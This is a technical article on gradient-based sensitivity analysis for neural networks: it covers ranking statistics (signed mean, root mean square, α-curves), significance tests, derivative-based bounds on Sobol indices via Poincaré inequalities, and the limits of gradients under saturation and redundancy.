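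The signed mean can still work tolerably well for choosing features. Varma (2020), in *Embedded Methods for Feature Selection in Neural Networks*, ranked features by the absolute value of the averaged gradient, then retrained networks on the top or bottom 10% of features. On handwritten digits, the top pixels gave 88% accuracy and the bottom pixels 15%. On recordings of spoken letters, the figures were 84% and 50%. Varma did not try the root mean square, so it is unclear how much the cancellation reduced accuracy.

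The other statistics have their own limits. The standard deviation is zero for any constant effect, so x₂ and x₃ get the same score. The mean absolute value, which Kärkkäinen (2015) used to score features, avoids cancellation but gives little weight to a feature that matters only occasionally. Suppose a feature has a sensitivity of 5 in 1% of cases and 0 in the rest. Its mean absolute value is 0.05, a tenth of the score of x₂. Its root mean square is 0.5, the same as that of x₂, so a rare strong effect and a constant weak one can get the same score. Its maximum is 5, but the maximum depends on a single input and can keep growing as the dataset grows.

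The root mean square is a sensible default for most rankings. When the features are independent, its square, the mean squared sensitivity, also gives an upper limit on how much of the output's variance can involve a feature.

### Linear, nonlinear and absent effects

The squared root mean square equals the squared signed mean plus the squared standard deviation. Reporting the mean and standard deviation separately therefore gives more information than the root mean square alone. Pizarroso and colleagues interpret the pair as follows:

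- If both are near zero, the feature has no effect on the output.
- If the mean is clearly not zero but the standard deviation is, the effect is linear.
- If the standard deviation is clearly above zero, the effect is nonlinear, whatever the mean.

"Nonlinear" is a slightly too narrow label for the last case. If y = x₁x₂, the sensitivity to x₁ is x₂, which varies from example to example, even though y is linear in x₁ for any fixed x₂. A large standard deviation means only that the slope varies, either because the feature's own effect is curved or because the feature interacts with another.

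Plotting each sensitivity against the feature's value helps to show where the feature's effect is positive and where it is negative. In the NeuralSens article, a network predicts Madrid's daily electricity demand from the temperature and the type of day. Its sensitivity to temperature is negative on cold days, when people use less heating as it gets warmer, and positive on hot days, when they use more air conditioning. These two effects would partly cancel in a signed mean over the whole year.

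The rule also needs a threshold for "near zero", and Pizarroso and colleagues offered none. Mandel and Barnett (2023) used a statistical test instead in *Permutation-based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks*. They subtract the signed mean from the sensitivities and fit a smooth curve to the remainders. If the effect is linear, the curve should be almost flat.

To find out how much curvature arises by chance, they first fit a simpler model in which the feature has a straight-line effect. They then shuffle that model's errors among the cases, add them back to its predictions to make artificial data, and train a new network on it. They repeat this 500 times and check how often an artificial dataset produces more curvature than the real one.

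In simulations with 500 cases, the test misclassified a linear effect as nonlinear 5% of the time, as intended. It detected squared and cubic effects every time, an absolute-value effect in 94% of simulations and a sine wave in 86%. The features were independent and did not interact, so the simulations do not show how well the test would handle interactions.

### Features that matter in only a few cases

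The mean absolute value, the root mean square and the maximum all belong to one family. For any number α of at least 1, one can raise the absolute sensitivities to the power α, average them and take the α-th root:

M_α = ((|s₁|^α + … + |s_N|^α)/N)^(1/α)

Setting α = 1 gives the mean absolute value and α = 2 gives the root mean square. As α grows, M_α approaches the maximum absolute value. In *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks*, Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2023) plot M_α against α for each feature and call the result an α-curve.

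The curve is flat if the feature's slope has the same size everywhere and rises otherwise. For the feature with a sensitivity of 5 in 1% of cases, the curve is at 0.05 when α = 1, 0.5 when α = 2 and 1.6 when α = 4, and it approaches 5 as α grows. The curve for x₂ in the NeuralSens example stays at 0.5. The two curves cross at α = 2, so x₂ ranks higher if the analyst chooses a smaller α and lower if the analyst chooses a larger one.

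Pizarroso and colleagues justify the whole family with one thought experiment. The feature is shifted slightly at every input in the dataset, by a different amount each time, and the worst case is the set of shifts that changes the outputs most. If no single shift may exceed some limit and the sizes of the output changes are added up, the worst-case change is proportional to the mean absolute sensitivity. Taking the square root of the summed squared changes instead gives the root mean square. If the limit applies to the total of all the shifts, the worst case shifts only the input with the largest absolute sensitivity, which gives the maximum. No value of α is correct for every purpose, because each fits a different kind of disturbance.

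Their main example has 50,000 cases with normally distributed features and the formula y = x₁² + 2x₂ + 0.1∛x₃. The slope for x₃ is only 0.03 at x₃ = 1, but it grows without limit as x₃ approaches zero. It exceeds the slope for x₂ only within about 0.002 of zero, a range that should contain fewer than 100 of the cases. x₃ scored as almost irrelevant by root mean square and by SHAP, a widely used attribution method. The α-curve for x₃ rose steeply beyond α = 4 and overtook the curve for x₂.

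Pizarroso and colleagues interpret this as local importance that the other methods missed. But moving x₃ across the whole steep region, from −0.002 to 0.002, changes the output by only about 0.025, while raising x₂ by 1 changes it by 2. The α-curve correctly shows a steep slope, but the steep region is too narrow for x₃ to have much effect on the output, so the low ranking from the other methods is right for most purposes. The example also falls outside the theorem behind the method, which assumes a smooth function, because the cube root has no finite slope at zero.

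The curves are more useful as a warning before pruning. If a feature's maximum sensitivity is low, its α-curve is low throughout, and the network barely responds to small changes in that feature at any recorded input. If the curve starts low but ends high, the analyst should examine the inputs with high sensitivity before deleting the feature.

A more realistic example is a network trained on Californian house prices. Longitude and latitude had the highest root-mean-square sensitivities, and latitude had the highest maximum. Pizarroso and colleagues suggest this may be because prices change sharply over short distances in some places. A map of prices fits this explanation, with peaks around San Francisco and Los Angeles. Yet shuffling latitude or longitude among the districts made the network's predictions slightly better. Location may matter greatly for house prices, but this network may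 not have learned to use it well.

### Averaging by class or region

A ranking applies to the cases over which the sensitivities are averaged, so averaging over only part of the dataset can reverse it. In the NeuralSens example, x₁ lies between −0.2 and 0.2 in about 16% of cases. When only these cases are used, the root-mean-square sensitivity to x₁ falls from 2 to about 0.23, while that of x₂ stays at 0.5, so x₂ ranks first instead of x₁.

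A classifier's outputs also need separate treatment. Pizarroso and colleagues trained a network to identify three species of iris from their petal and sepal dimensions. The mean signed sensitivity to petal length was −0.07 for the setosa output, −0.10 for versicolor and 0.21 for virginica. These average only 0.01 because the positive and negative values cancel, although petal length was the most influential feature for every species. Root mean square sensitivities are never negative, so they can't cancel, and the average of the three is 0.23.

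Even the figure for a single output can mislead. Versicolor petals are longer than those of setosa and shorter than those of virginica, so lengthening the petals of a setosa flower should make versicolor more likely, while lengthening those of a versicolor flower should eventually make it less likely. The signed mean of −0.10 combines the two effects. The standard deviation of 0.18 suggests that the mean averages out differences between flowers, and a separate mean for each species would probably reveal them.

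*Full Bayesian Significance Testing for Neural Networks* (2024) uses the derivative at a single case, or its average over a chosen region or the whole population, to test statistically whether a feature matters at that level. Because one overall average can miss a complicated pattern, the paper also proposes summarising the evidence from individual cases by quantiles.

### Influential combinations of features

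Two networks can have identical root-mean-square sensitivities and still use their features differently. An example is a = x₁² + x₂² and b = (x₁ + x₂)²/√2, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and standard normal. Each feature has a root-mean-square sensitivity of 2 in both functions. But b depends only on the sum of the features, so raising x₁ and lowering x₂ by the same amount leaves it unchanged.

The average gradient outer product captures this difference. At each input, multiply every pair of sensitivities, including each sensitivity by itself, and arrange the products in a square matrix. Then average the matrices over the dataset. If ∇f is the gradient written as a column and ∇fᵀ is the same list written as a row, the result is

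C = E[∇f ∇fᵀ]

where E stands for the average. The entries on the diagonal are the mean squared sensitivities. The others show whether the sensitivities to two features tend to be large together, and with the same or opposite signs. For a, the rows of C are (4, 0) and (0, 4). For b, they are (4, 4) and (4, 4).

Each eigenvector of C is a direction in the input space, representing a combination of features, and its eigenvalue is the mean squared slope in that direction. For b, the eigenvalue is 8 in the direction where both features rise equally and 0 in the direction where one rises and the other falls by the same amount. For a, every direction has an eigenvalue of 4, so no combination stands out. In the NeuralSens example, the sensitivities are uncorrelated enough for C to be diagonal, with entries 4, 0.25 and 0, so the eigenvectors are the individual features.

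If only a few eigenvalues are large, an analyst can approximate the function using only the corresponding combinations of features. Paul Constantine and his colleagues developed this into the method of active subspaces. *Global Activity Scores* (Yue and Ökten, 2025) describes how to rank individual features using these combinations. Each feature gets an "activity score", which is the sum, over the combinations kept, of the eigenvalue times the square of the feature's weight in the eigenvector. If the analyst keeps every combination, the score equals the feature's mean squared sensitivity. Dropping some combinations can lower the score but never raise it.

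Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2024) used the same matrix in a theory of how networks learn. They proposed that training makes a layer's weights amplify the directions with the largest eigenvalues.

The eigenvectors depend on the features' units, just as individual sensitivities do, so the features need a common scale first. The method also relies on accurate gradients, so Yue and Ökten replace each derivative with the change in output between two randomly chosen values of the feature, divided by the distance between them. In their tests, this gave more stable rankings for noisy functions and similar rankings for functions without noise.

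### Which inputs to average over

Steppe compares the ideal measure, the average absolute sensitivity over the entire input space, with three substitutes that require less computation: Ruck's one-feature-at-a-time measure, an average over random points in the input space, and an average over the recorded data alone.

Averaging sensitivities over the recorded cases can give very different scores from averaging over the whole input space. If two classes are well separated, the network's output changes most steeply in the gap between them, where there are no data. The recorded cases lie on the flatter parts of the function, so averaging over them gives lower scores.

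To test whether the ranking gets worse, Steppe trained networks on two classes that differed in one real feature, and added a second feature of pure noise. In three versions of the problem, the classes did not overlap, overlapped slightly or overlapped heavily. Steppe trained 30 networks for each setting and divided the real feature's score by the noise feature's. With one hidden unit, the four ways of choosing the points gave average ratios of about 9 without overlap, 15 to 18 with slight overlap, and 14 to 18 with heavy overlap.

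In a network with a single hidden unit, however, the choice of points cannot affect this ratio, because each sensitivity is the feature's weight multiplied by a shared factor, which cancels. The spread from 15 to 18 probably reflects differences between training runs. Steppe also found similar ratios for the ideal measure and the recorded data in networks with more hidden units, which are a better test. But a single hidden unit was enough to solve all three problems, so these results provide little evidence about functions such as x₁² − 0.5x₂, where the ranking of the features changes from region to region.

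Steppe recommends computing sensitivities at the recorded data points, because this takes the fewest calculations and stays where the network had data to learn from. This is good advice for describing how a network behaves on familiar inputs, but an analyst worried about unusual inputs would need to include some of those too.

The number of hidden units and the length of training mattered more than the choice of points. With heavy overlap and one hidden unit, longer training raised the ratio of the real feature's score to the noise feature's. With spare hidden units, longer training lowered the ratio because the extra units began to fit the noise feature. The error rate did not change, so it could not be used to detect this decline. With slight overlap and two hidden units, the ratio began to fall only after about 5,000 passes through the training data. Without overlap, however, spare units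 raised the ratio until longer training lowered it again.

The NeuralSens results look more reassuring. Pizarroso and colleagues trained 50 networks at each of three sizes (1, 10 and 20 hidden units), using different random starting weights. The summary statistics hardly varied between runs for networks large enough to predict well. But the data had very little noise and only three features, which limited how much the networks could differ, so Steppe's experiments are the better guide to noisy classification problems.

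### Deciding whether a score differs from zero

The trained network in the NeuralSens example had a root-mean-square sensitivity of 0.03 to x₃, a feature with no connection to the output. The derivatives are exact, so this network does respond slightly to x₃. But because the score can't be negative, accidents of the data and the training will almost always give even an irrelevant feature a positive score. To judge whether a score reflects a real relationship, the analyst needs to know how large a score an irrelevant feature would get by chance.

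Steppe describes a simple method by Belue and Bauer that adds a column of random numbers to the data as a feature known to be irrelevant. The method trains the network many times from different starting weights and computes every feature's score each time. It keeps only the features whose average score lies above a confidence interval for the random column's average score.

This is easy to do with any network, but repeating the training on the same data measures only the randomness of training. An irrelevant feature may happen to correlate slightly with the target in that dataset, and because more runs narrow the confidence interval, it could eventually pass. Using several random columns or collecting new data would make this mistake less likely.

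Resampling methods also account for chance variation in the data. The bootstrap creates many artificial datasets from the real one and recalculates a statistic on each to see how much it varies. Racine's *Consistent Significance Testing for Nonparametric Regression* used it to test derivatives in a different kind of statistical model. White and Racine's *Statistical Inference, the Bootstrap, and Neural-Network Modeling* (2001) then proposed bootstrap tests of whether a network's inputs are irrelevant, individually or as a group. In a small simulation, the tests had reasonable false-alarm and detection rates.

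Mandel and Barnett instead test a feature's significance by shuffling its values. They compute the feature's mean squared sensitivity, shuffle its values among the cases, retrain the network and compute the score again. They repeat the shuffling and retraining 500 times, and the p-value is the proportion of shuffled datasets with a higher score than the real one. A feature counts as significant if its p-value is at most 5%.

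With independent features, the test raised false alarms in 2% to 6% of simulations. It also detected abrupt interactions that simpler statistical models missed. But shuffling a feature destroys its correlation with the other features as well as with the target. The false alarm rate rose to 9% when Mandel and Barnett gave the features correlations averaging 0.13, and to 32% at an average of 0.60, which they took from real questionnaire data on concussion. The test also needs 500 new networks for every feature, which rules it out for large models.

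Horel and Giesecke (2019), in *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*, avoid retraining by deriving how the mean squared sensitivity of an irrelevant feature would be distributed if the dataset and the number of hidden units both grew indefinitely. The proof covers only networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, whose outputs rise smoothly from 0 to 1.

The resulting distribution is hard to calculate, so they approximate it in two ways. The first represents the possible functions as sums of sine and cosine waves and cuts the sum short. The second generates 500 networks with random weights, uses a random draw to simulate which of them would best fit pure noise, and records that network's mean squared sensitivity. Repeating the draw 10,000 times shows how large a score chance alone could produce.

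In tests on 250 simulated datasets of 100,000 cases each, with seven relevant features and one irrelevant one, both versions detected every relevant feature in every dataset. The first version also flagged the irrelevant feature in 35% of the datasets, compared with an intended rate of 5%, while the second never flagged it.

The test is probably too strict, since it was designed to raise false alarms 5% of the time and raised none, a result Horel and Giesecke call perfect. It might miss weak effects, and the simulation contained none that were hard to find. In one trained network, the weakest relevant feature had a mean squared sensitivity of 0.01, about 2,400 times that of the irrelevant one.

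They also ran the second version with correlated features, and the false alarm rate was only 0.4%. But only the relevant features were correlated with each other. The irrelevant one was independent of the rest, so this experiment did not cover the situation in which Mandel and Barnett's test failed.

Finally, they applied the second version to 76,247 house sales in Merced County, California, and found all but four of the 68 features significant. The previous sale price had a mean squared sensitivity of 1.64 and the floor area only 0.06, yet both were significant. With so much data, a very small effect can be statistically significant, so the test removed a few useless features but was little help in choosing among the rest.

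## What the average squared gradient guarantees about output variance

The mean squared sensitivity has a proven meaning when the features are independent: it limits how much of the output's variance can involve a feature. Statisticians call it the derivative-based global sensitivity measure and write it as

ν = E[(∂f/∂x)²]

A low ν can show that a feature hardly matters to the output's variance, but a high ν shows much less.

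### The total Sobol index

The total Sobol index measures a feature's share of the output's variance. For x₁, it is the variance of the output when only x₁ varies, averaged over many settings of the other features and divided by the output's total variance.

In the earlier example, f = x₁² − 0.5x₂ with independent standard normal features, freezing x₂ leaves a variance of 2, and freezing x₁ leaves 0.25. The total variance is 2.25, so the indices are 2/2.25 = 0.89 for x₁ and 0.25/2.25 = 0.11 for x₂.

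These indices add up to 1 because the features do not interact. They do interact in f = x₁x₂, which has a variance of 1. Holding x₂ fixed leaves a variance of x₂², which averages 1, so x₁ has an index of 1, and by symmetry so does x₂. The indices add up to 2 because all of the variance comes from the interaction, and each index counts it in full.

Another way to get the same number is to replace the feature's value in each case with a fresh random draw from its distribution and record the squared change in the output. The index is half the average squared change, divided by the output variance. Shuffling a column has nearly the same effect as drawing new values. If a network predicts its target perfectly, its model reliance under squared error is therefore twice the index times the output variance.

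Estimating the indices this way takes one extra run per feature for each sampled case, or about ten million runs for 10,000 features and 1,000 cases. *Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices* (Kucherenko and Song, 2016) reports that computing all the derivatives for one case takes no more computation than six runs, so 1,000 cases would take at most the equivalent of 6,000 runs. Even when the derivatives are computed without a backward pass, ν needs 10 to 100 times fewer runs than the Sobol indices, according to *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures* (2012).

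### The inequality and its proof

Sobol’ and Kucherenko (2009), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures and their link with global sensitivity indices*, connected the two quantities. For a feature that is independent of the others,

total Sobol index ≤ C × ν / Var(f)

C is the Poincaré constant, which depends only on the feature's distribution. It is 1/π², or about 0.10, for a uniform distribution on (0, 1), and 1 for a standard normal distribution. Changing the feature's unit multiplies C and ν by factors that cancel, so the bound does not depend on the unit. For a normal feature, C is the variance, so C × ν is the mean squared sensitivity after the usual scaling by the standard deviation.

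Heredia, Joulin and Roustant (2024), in *On One Dimensional Weighted Poincaré Inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis*, give a proof that comes down to four steps:

1. Freeze every feature except x₁. The output is now a function of x₁ alone. Subtract its average over x₁ to get a function u with mean zero. The average is a constant, so the slope of u is still ∂f/∂x₁.
2. Apply the Poincaré inequality to u. It states that the variance of a function of one variable is at most C times its average squared slope.
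3. Average both sides over all settings of the frozen features. The left side becomes the part of the variance that involves x₁, and the right side becomes C × ν.
4. Divide both sides by Var(f).

The Poincaré inequality formalizes the idea that a function that is nearly flat everywhere cannot vary much. A weaker version for the uniform distribution on (0, 1) can be proved in a few lines. For two random points a and b, the difference u(b) − u(a) is the integral of the slope of u between them. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of this difference is at most the distance between the points times the integral of the squared slope between them, and that integral cannot exceed the average squared slope over (0, 1).

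The variance of u is half the average squared difference between its values at two random points. The distance between those points averages 1/3, so the variance is at most 1/6 of the average squared slope. A sharper argument reduces 1/6 to 1/π². No smaller constant works for every function, because cos(πx) has a variance of 1/2 and an average squared slope of π²/2.

The third step requires the features to be independent, so that x₁ has the same distribution, and therefore the same C, whatever values the other features are fixed at. If the features are correlated, fixing some of them changes the distribution of x₁, and the proof fails.

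The function must also have no jumps. ReLU networks qualify because they have kinks but no jumps. The guarantee fails for a network of threshold units, which switch abruptly from 0 to 1, because the network's slope is zero almost everywhere even though its output varies.

### Clearing a feature

For f = x₁² − 0.5x₂, the average squared gradient ν is 4 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂. Both features have C = 1 and the output variance is 2.25, so the upper bounds on their sensitivity indices are 4/2.25 = 1.78 and 0.25/2.25 = 0.11. The true indices are 0.89 and 0.11.

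The bound for x₂ is exact, as it always is for a normal feature with a purely linear effect. The bound for x₁ is useless by itself, because no index can exceed 1. But since at most 11% of the variance involves x₂, at least 89% must come from x₁, the only other feature. With many features, this reasoning works for one of them only if the bounds for all the others add up to less than 1.

The bound is therefore mainly useful for screening, or finding features that the analyst can ignore. Roustant and colleagues suggest treating a feature as unimportant if its bound is below, say, 5% of the output's variance. If the analyst then fixes that feature at a value drawn at random from its distribution, the expected mean squared change in the output is at most twice that, or 10% of the variance, by the fresh-draw calculation.

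The bounds add up when the analyst fixes several features. A hundred features with bounds of 1% each could together account for all the variance, so the individual bounds do not show that it is safe to remove them all. Variance also gives little weight to rare events. A feature that moves the output by one standard deviation in 1% of cases, and has no effect in the rest, accounts for only about 1% of the variance. It would be judged unimportant by this measure even if those cases were the ones the analyst cared about.

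Proving that a feature is important without relying on the bounds for all the others requires a lower bound. For normally distributed features, Kucherenko and Song derive one from the signed mean of the sensitivities. The index is at least the square of this mean times the feature's variance, divided by Var(f). In the example, this gives 0 for x₁ and 0.11 for x₂. The upper and lower bounds for x₂ are equal, so its index is 0.11. The bounds for x₁ alone allow any value from 0 to 1.

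Their lower bounds for uniform features also require the output at the ends of each feature's range, so the number of runs again grows with the number of features. Even for a linear function, the best of these bounds reaches only 48% of the true index. Another lower bound uses the smallest slope instead of an average. If the slope of a uniform feature on (0, 1) never falls below c in absolute value, its index is at least c²/(12 Var(f)). This bound proves that the feature is important, but the condition must hold over the whole input space, which is hard to check for a large network.

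### Steep slopes that add little variance

A ranking by ν can be badly wrong even when the features are independent and the derivatives exact. Take

f = x₁ + 0.1 sin(10πx₂)

with both features uniform on (0, 1). The slope for x₁ is always 1, so its ν is 1. The slope for x₂ is π cos(10πx₂), which gives a ν of π²/2, or about 4.9. Ranking by ν puts x₂ well ahead.

Yet x₂ can change the output by at most 0.2, while x₁ can change it by 1. x₂ contributes a variance of 0.005 and x₁ contributes 0.083, so x₂ accounts for only about 6% of the total. The upper bound on its index is 5.7, a hundred times the true value. Doubling the frequency of the sine wave would quadruple ν without changing the variance. The mean absolute sensitivity also ranks x₂ first, at twice the value for x₁.

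Sobol' and Kucherenko published a counterexample without any oscillation, which Yue and Ökten recomputed. It has four features, all uniform on (0, 1):

f = (x₁ − ½) + (x₂ − ½) + (x₃ − ½) + (x₄ − ½) + 50(x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½)⁵

| Feature | Total Sobol index | ν | Bound on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.289 | 1.22 | 0.35 |
| x₂ | 0.289 | 3.26 | 0.94 |
| x₃ | 0.237 | 1 | 0.29 |
| x₄ | 0.237 | 1 | 0.29 |

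The first two features have exactly the same total index, but ν is more than two and a half times as large for x₂. The difference comes from the fifth power. The slope for x₂ is close to 1 in the middle of its range and rises to 8.8 at the corner where x₁ and x₂ both equal 1. Squaring gives these steep edges a large weight in ν, but they add little variance because few values of x₂ lie that far out.

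Kucherenko and Iooss (2014) conclude in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* that a small ν implies a small total index, but that rankings of influential features by ν and by total index can be expected to agree only for linear and nearly linear models.

### Larger steps instead of slopes

One remedy is to measure changes over larger distances, as Yue and Ökten do with the global activity score, a finite-difference version of the activity score. If we keep every combination of features, x₂ in the sine example scores about 0.87 and x₁ scores 1. The order is now correct, but the scores are close even though x₁ contributes almost 17 times as much variance.

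In the counterexample from Sobol' and Kucherenko, the scores correctly rank x₁ and x₂ above x₃ and x₄, but they still rank x₂ above x₁, though by a smaller margin than ν does. The guarantee is also weaker. For uniform features on (0, 1), the total index is at most half the score divided by Var(f). For a linear function, this bound is six times the total index.

The larger steps help more when the output is noisy. Yue and Ökten tested a function of ten features, with linear effects of increasing size and two interactions, and added a random error to every output. They estimated the derivatives with a step of 0.001. Dividing by such a small step turns output errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 into slope errors of about 14. This adds about 200 to each feature's ν, whereas the true values lie between 9 and 108.

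At that noise level, ν still ranked most of the features correctly but made them look far more alike. With ten times as much noise, ν no longer identified the important features, but the global activity scores still matched the Sobol indices' ranking except for features 1 and 6. After another tenfold increase, the activity scores also gave far too much weight to unimportant features.

This is a good reason to avoid tiny steps in a noisy simulation, but it does not apply to a backward pass through a fixed network, which does not divide by a step. The global activity scores also need about ten runs per feature for each sampled case. Yue and Ökten acknowledge that Morris's older finite-difference screening measure was at least as robust in the noisy test.

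Yue and Ökten's second example shows how rescaling the scores can hide a feature. It models an electricity network with 14 nodes, where the features are the power at each node and the output is the voltage at one of them. They divided each ν by the sum of ν over all features, and four nodes had shares of at most 0.00003. One of these four had a total Sobol index of 0.22, the second largest.

This is consistent with the inequality. A share compares a feature's ν with the other features' ν, so one very large value can push the other shares towards zero. The bound compares C × ν with the variance of the output. If the model meets the theorem's conditions, the true bound for the node with an index of 0.22 must be at least 0.22. Screening should therefore use the bound rather than the shares.

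### Gaps in the data

For some distributions, the output can vary even when ν is zero. Roustant and colleagues give the example of a feature distributed uniformly over two ranges, (0, 1) and (2, 3). A smooth function can equal 0 on the lower range and 1 on the upper one, rising only in the gap between them. Its slope is zero at every possible data point, so ν is zero, but its variance is 0.25. No finite C can make the inequality true, so this distribution has no Poincaré constant.

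A network with a single sigmoid unit can come very close to this. Let

f = 1/(1 + e^(30 − 20x₁)) + 0.01x₂

where x₁ has the distribution with the gap and x₂ is an independent standard normal feature. The sigmoid is below 0.00005 everywhere in the lower range and above 0.99995 everywhere in the upper one. ν is about 0.00000002 for x₁ and 0.0001 for x₂, so x₂ ranks first by a factor of almost 5,000. Yet x₁ accounts for 99.96% of the variance.

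An analyst who overlooked the gap might use the constant for a uniform feature on (0, 3), which is 9/π², or about 0.91. The bound for x₁ would then be less than one part in ten million, so the analyst would discard x₁ even though it is the only feature that matters.

A few cases in the gap make C finite but very large. If 1% of the data lie evenly between 1 and 2, a function that rises in a straight line across the gap has a variance of about 0.25 and a ν of 0.01, so C must be at least about 25. Yue and Ökten reproduce a general upper limit on C that shows why. It depends on a ratio at each point, the share of the data above or below that point (whichever is smaller) divided by the density of the data there. The limit is four times the square of the largest ratio, so it is large wherever a thinly populated region separates two large groups.

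Classifiers are especially prone to this problem because their outputs often change most steeply in the gaps between classes. Binary features are the extreme case. All their values lie at two separate points, so the inequality does not bound the output variance.

Too small a sample can produce the same mistake even when the distribution has no gap. Suppose a feature is uniform on (0, 1), and the output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0.500 to 0.501 but is flat elsewhere. The true ν is 1,000, but a sample of 100 cases has a 90% chance of missing the steep part and giving an estimate of zero. The theorem's guarantee applies to the average over the whole distribution, not to an estimate from recorded cases.

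### Tighter bounds from weighted slopes

The ordinary bound gives a steep slope the same weight at the edge of a feature's range as in the middle. But a sharp jump in the output near x = 0.5 separates half of the cases from the other half, while a jump of the same size near x = 0.01 separates only 1% of the cases from the rest and so adds far less variance.

Weighted Poincaré inequalities correct for this by multiplying each squared slope by a weight w(x) before averaging:

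total Sobol index ≤ E[w(x)(∂f/∂x)²] / Var(f)

For a uniform feature on (0, 1), a standard weight for the squared gradient is x(1 − x)/2, which equals 0.125 at x = 0.5 and 0.005 at x = 0.01. The ordinary bound uses a weight of 0.101 everywhere. Kucherenko and Song show that when the output is linear in the feature, the weighted bound is exact and the ordinary bound is 22% too high.

In the counterexample from Sobol' and Kucherenko, the weighted bounds for x₁, x₃ and x₄ equal their true indices. The bound for x₂ falls from 0.94 to 0.38, much closer to its true index of 0.289. In the sine example, where the steep slopes occur throughout the range, the bound for x₂ falls only from 5.7 to 4.6, and x₂ still ranks first. For a standard normal feature, the corresponding weight is 1 everywhere, so the bound for x₁ in f = x₁² − 0.5x₂ remains 1.78.

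Heredia and colleagues fit the weight to the data. They first estimate the feature's average effect on the output, then construct the weight that would make the bound exact for an effect of that shape. They tested this on f = x₁ + x₂² + x₃³ + x₄⁴ + x₅⁵, with uniform features and 150 sampled cases. The fitted weights gave the tightest bound for every feature, and the ordinary inequality gave the loosest. In a second test, where the features interacted, only the fitted weight gave a useful bound for the most influential feature.

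The method's guarantee holds only if the output always rises or always falls as the input increases. In a model of river flooding, the cost of maintaining a dyke first falls and then rises with the dyke's height, and all the bounds for height were poor. The same restriction rules out a guarantee for x₁².

Weights also extend the theory to some heavy-tailed features, in which extreme values are relatively common. Incomes, for example, often roughly follow a Pareto distribution, which has no ordinary Poincaré constant. If its variance is finite, a weighted inequality still holds, using a weight that grows roughly as the square of the feature. The bound then depends on the average of the squared slope times the squared feature value, which resembles the average square of gradient times input.

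*On Weighted Poincaré Inequalities for Multivariate Liouville Distributions* (Heredia, 2026) partly relaxes the assumption of independence. Features within a block may depend on each other, provided the blocks are independent, and the bound applies to each block as a whole. In the flood model, with only 80 sampled cases, the weighted bounds were tighter than the ordinary ones for every block. They were also close to the true indices, except for the effect of dyke height on cost. The method cannot rank the features inside a block. It also needs a known form of dependence within each block, so it does not yet cover an arbitrary table of correlated features.

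Gradients can also help estimate the Sobol indices themselves. In *Gradient-enhanced global sensitivity analysis with Poincaré chaos expansions*, Roustant, Lüthen and colleagues (2026) approximate the model by a weighted sum of standard functions, fitted to both its outputs and its gradients. A feature's total index is then the sum of the squared coefficients of the functions that involve it, divided by the sum of the squared coefficients of all the functions except the constant. This gave accurate indices for a flood model from limited data. Heredia and colleagues had already found that a short expansion of this kind worked well for dyke height, where their upper bounds had failed.

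For large networks, an analyst may be able to skip the bound and estimate Sobol indices from existing pairs of inputs and outputs, without running the model again for each feature. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (Portone, Debusschere and colleagues, 2025) makes this practical for networks with more than 10,000 features by processing the data in batches to save memory. The usual division of a feature's range into groups with equal numbers of cases can bias the estimates, even in large samples, so the paper also allows other divisions.

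## Small changes and large changes: saturation, redundancy and noise

A derivative describes an infinitely small change, but people usually ask about larger ones. A bank might want to know what the network would predict if a customer's credit limit doubled. The gradient gives a good estimate only if the network's output is close to linear over the whole change. Otherwise, changing a feature can have a large effect even if its gradient is zero, or almost no effect even if its gradient is large.

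### How the error grows with the step

For a smooth function of one feature, Taylor's formula gives the output after a change of size δ:

f(x + δ) = f(x) + f′(x)δ + ½f″(x)δ² + terms in δ³ and higher

A prediction based on the sensitivity f′(x) stops after the second term. The next term depends on f″, the rate at which the slope itself changes. Because it contains δ², doubling a small change roughly quadruples the error. For f = x² at x = 3, where the slope is 6, the error is exactly δ²:

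| Change in x | Change predicted from the slope | Actual change | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| −3 | −18 | −9 | 9 |

When several features change together, interactions between them add to the error. For f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), both slopes are 1, so they predict that raising both features by 1 will increase the output by 2, but it increases by 3. The slopes exactly predict the effect of raising either feature alone, so an analyst who changed one feature at a time would miss this error.

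ReLU networks behave differently because they consist of linear pieces joined at kinks. Within a piece the slope is constant, so f″ is zero and the prediction is exact. The error begins when the change crosses a kink. The distance to that kink can't be determined from the slope and curvature at the starting point.

### Saturated and redundant features

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a minimal example of saturation:

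f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises in a straight line until x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the ReLU's input is −1, so its slope is 0 and so is the gradient. Yet moving x from 2 to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. Similarly, a credit network might treat every income above $100,000 as equally safe. Its sensitivity to income would then be zero for an applicant earning $200,000, even if income was the main reason for the good score.

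Averaging over a dataset helps if enough cases lie on the sloping part. If x is uniform between 0 and 4, a quarter of the cases have a slope of 1, and the root-mean-square sensitivity is 0.5. Averaging does not help if all the data lie on the flat parts, as in the earlier example of a feature with a gap in its distribution.

Redundancy is harder to detect. Take

f = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

at the input (1, 1). A network can compute this as 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) when the features are not negative, and Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a network of this kind. The sum is 2, well past the kink, so both gradients are 0. Setting x₁ to 0 leaves the output at 1, because x₂ is enough to keep it there. The same is true of setting x₂ to 0. But setting both to 0 lowers the output by 1.

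Intervening on single features therefore gives the same misleading result as the gradient. Each zero is correct, because removing either x₁ or x₂ does not change the output while the other is present. But it would be a mistake to conclude that neither feature matters and delete both.

To find redundant pairs, an analyst has to change two features at once. The credit-card network described earlier had 23 features, which makes 253 pairs. Groups of three or more features could also be redundant, and checking every combination would take more than eight million runs per customer.

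### Large gradients with little effect

The slope can also overstate a feature's effect when the function is steep but keeps changing direction, like the earlier sine wave that added little variance. For f = 0.01 sin(1000x), the slope at x = 1 is 5.6, but changing x from 1 to 0 changes the output by only 0.008. The slope predicts the change in output well only for steps much smaller than 0.001.

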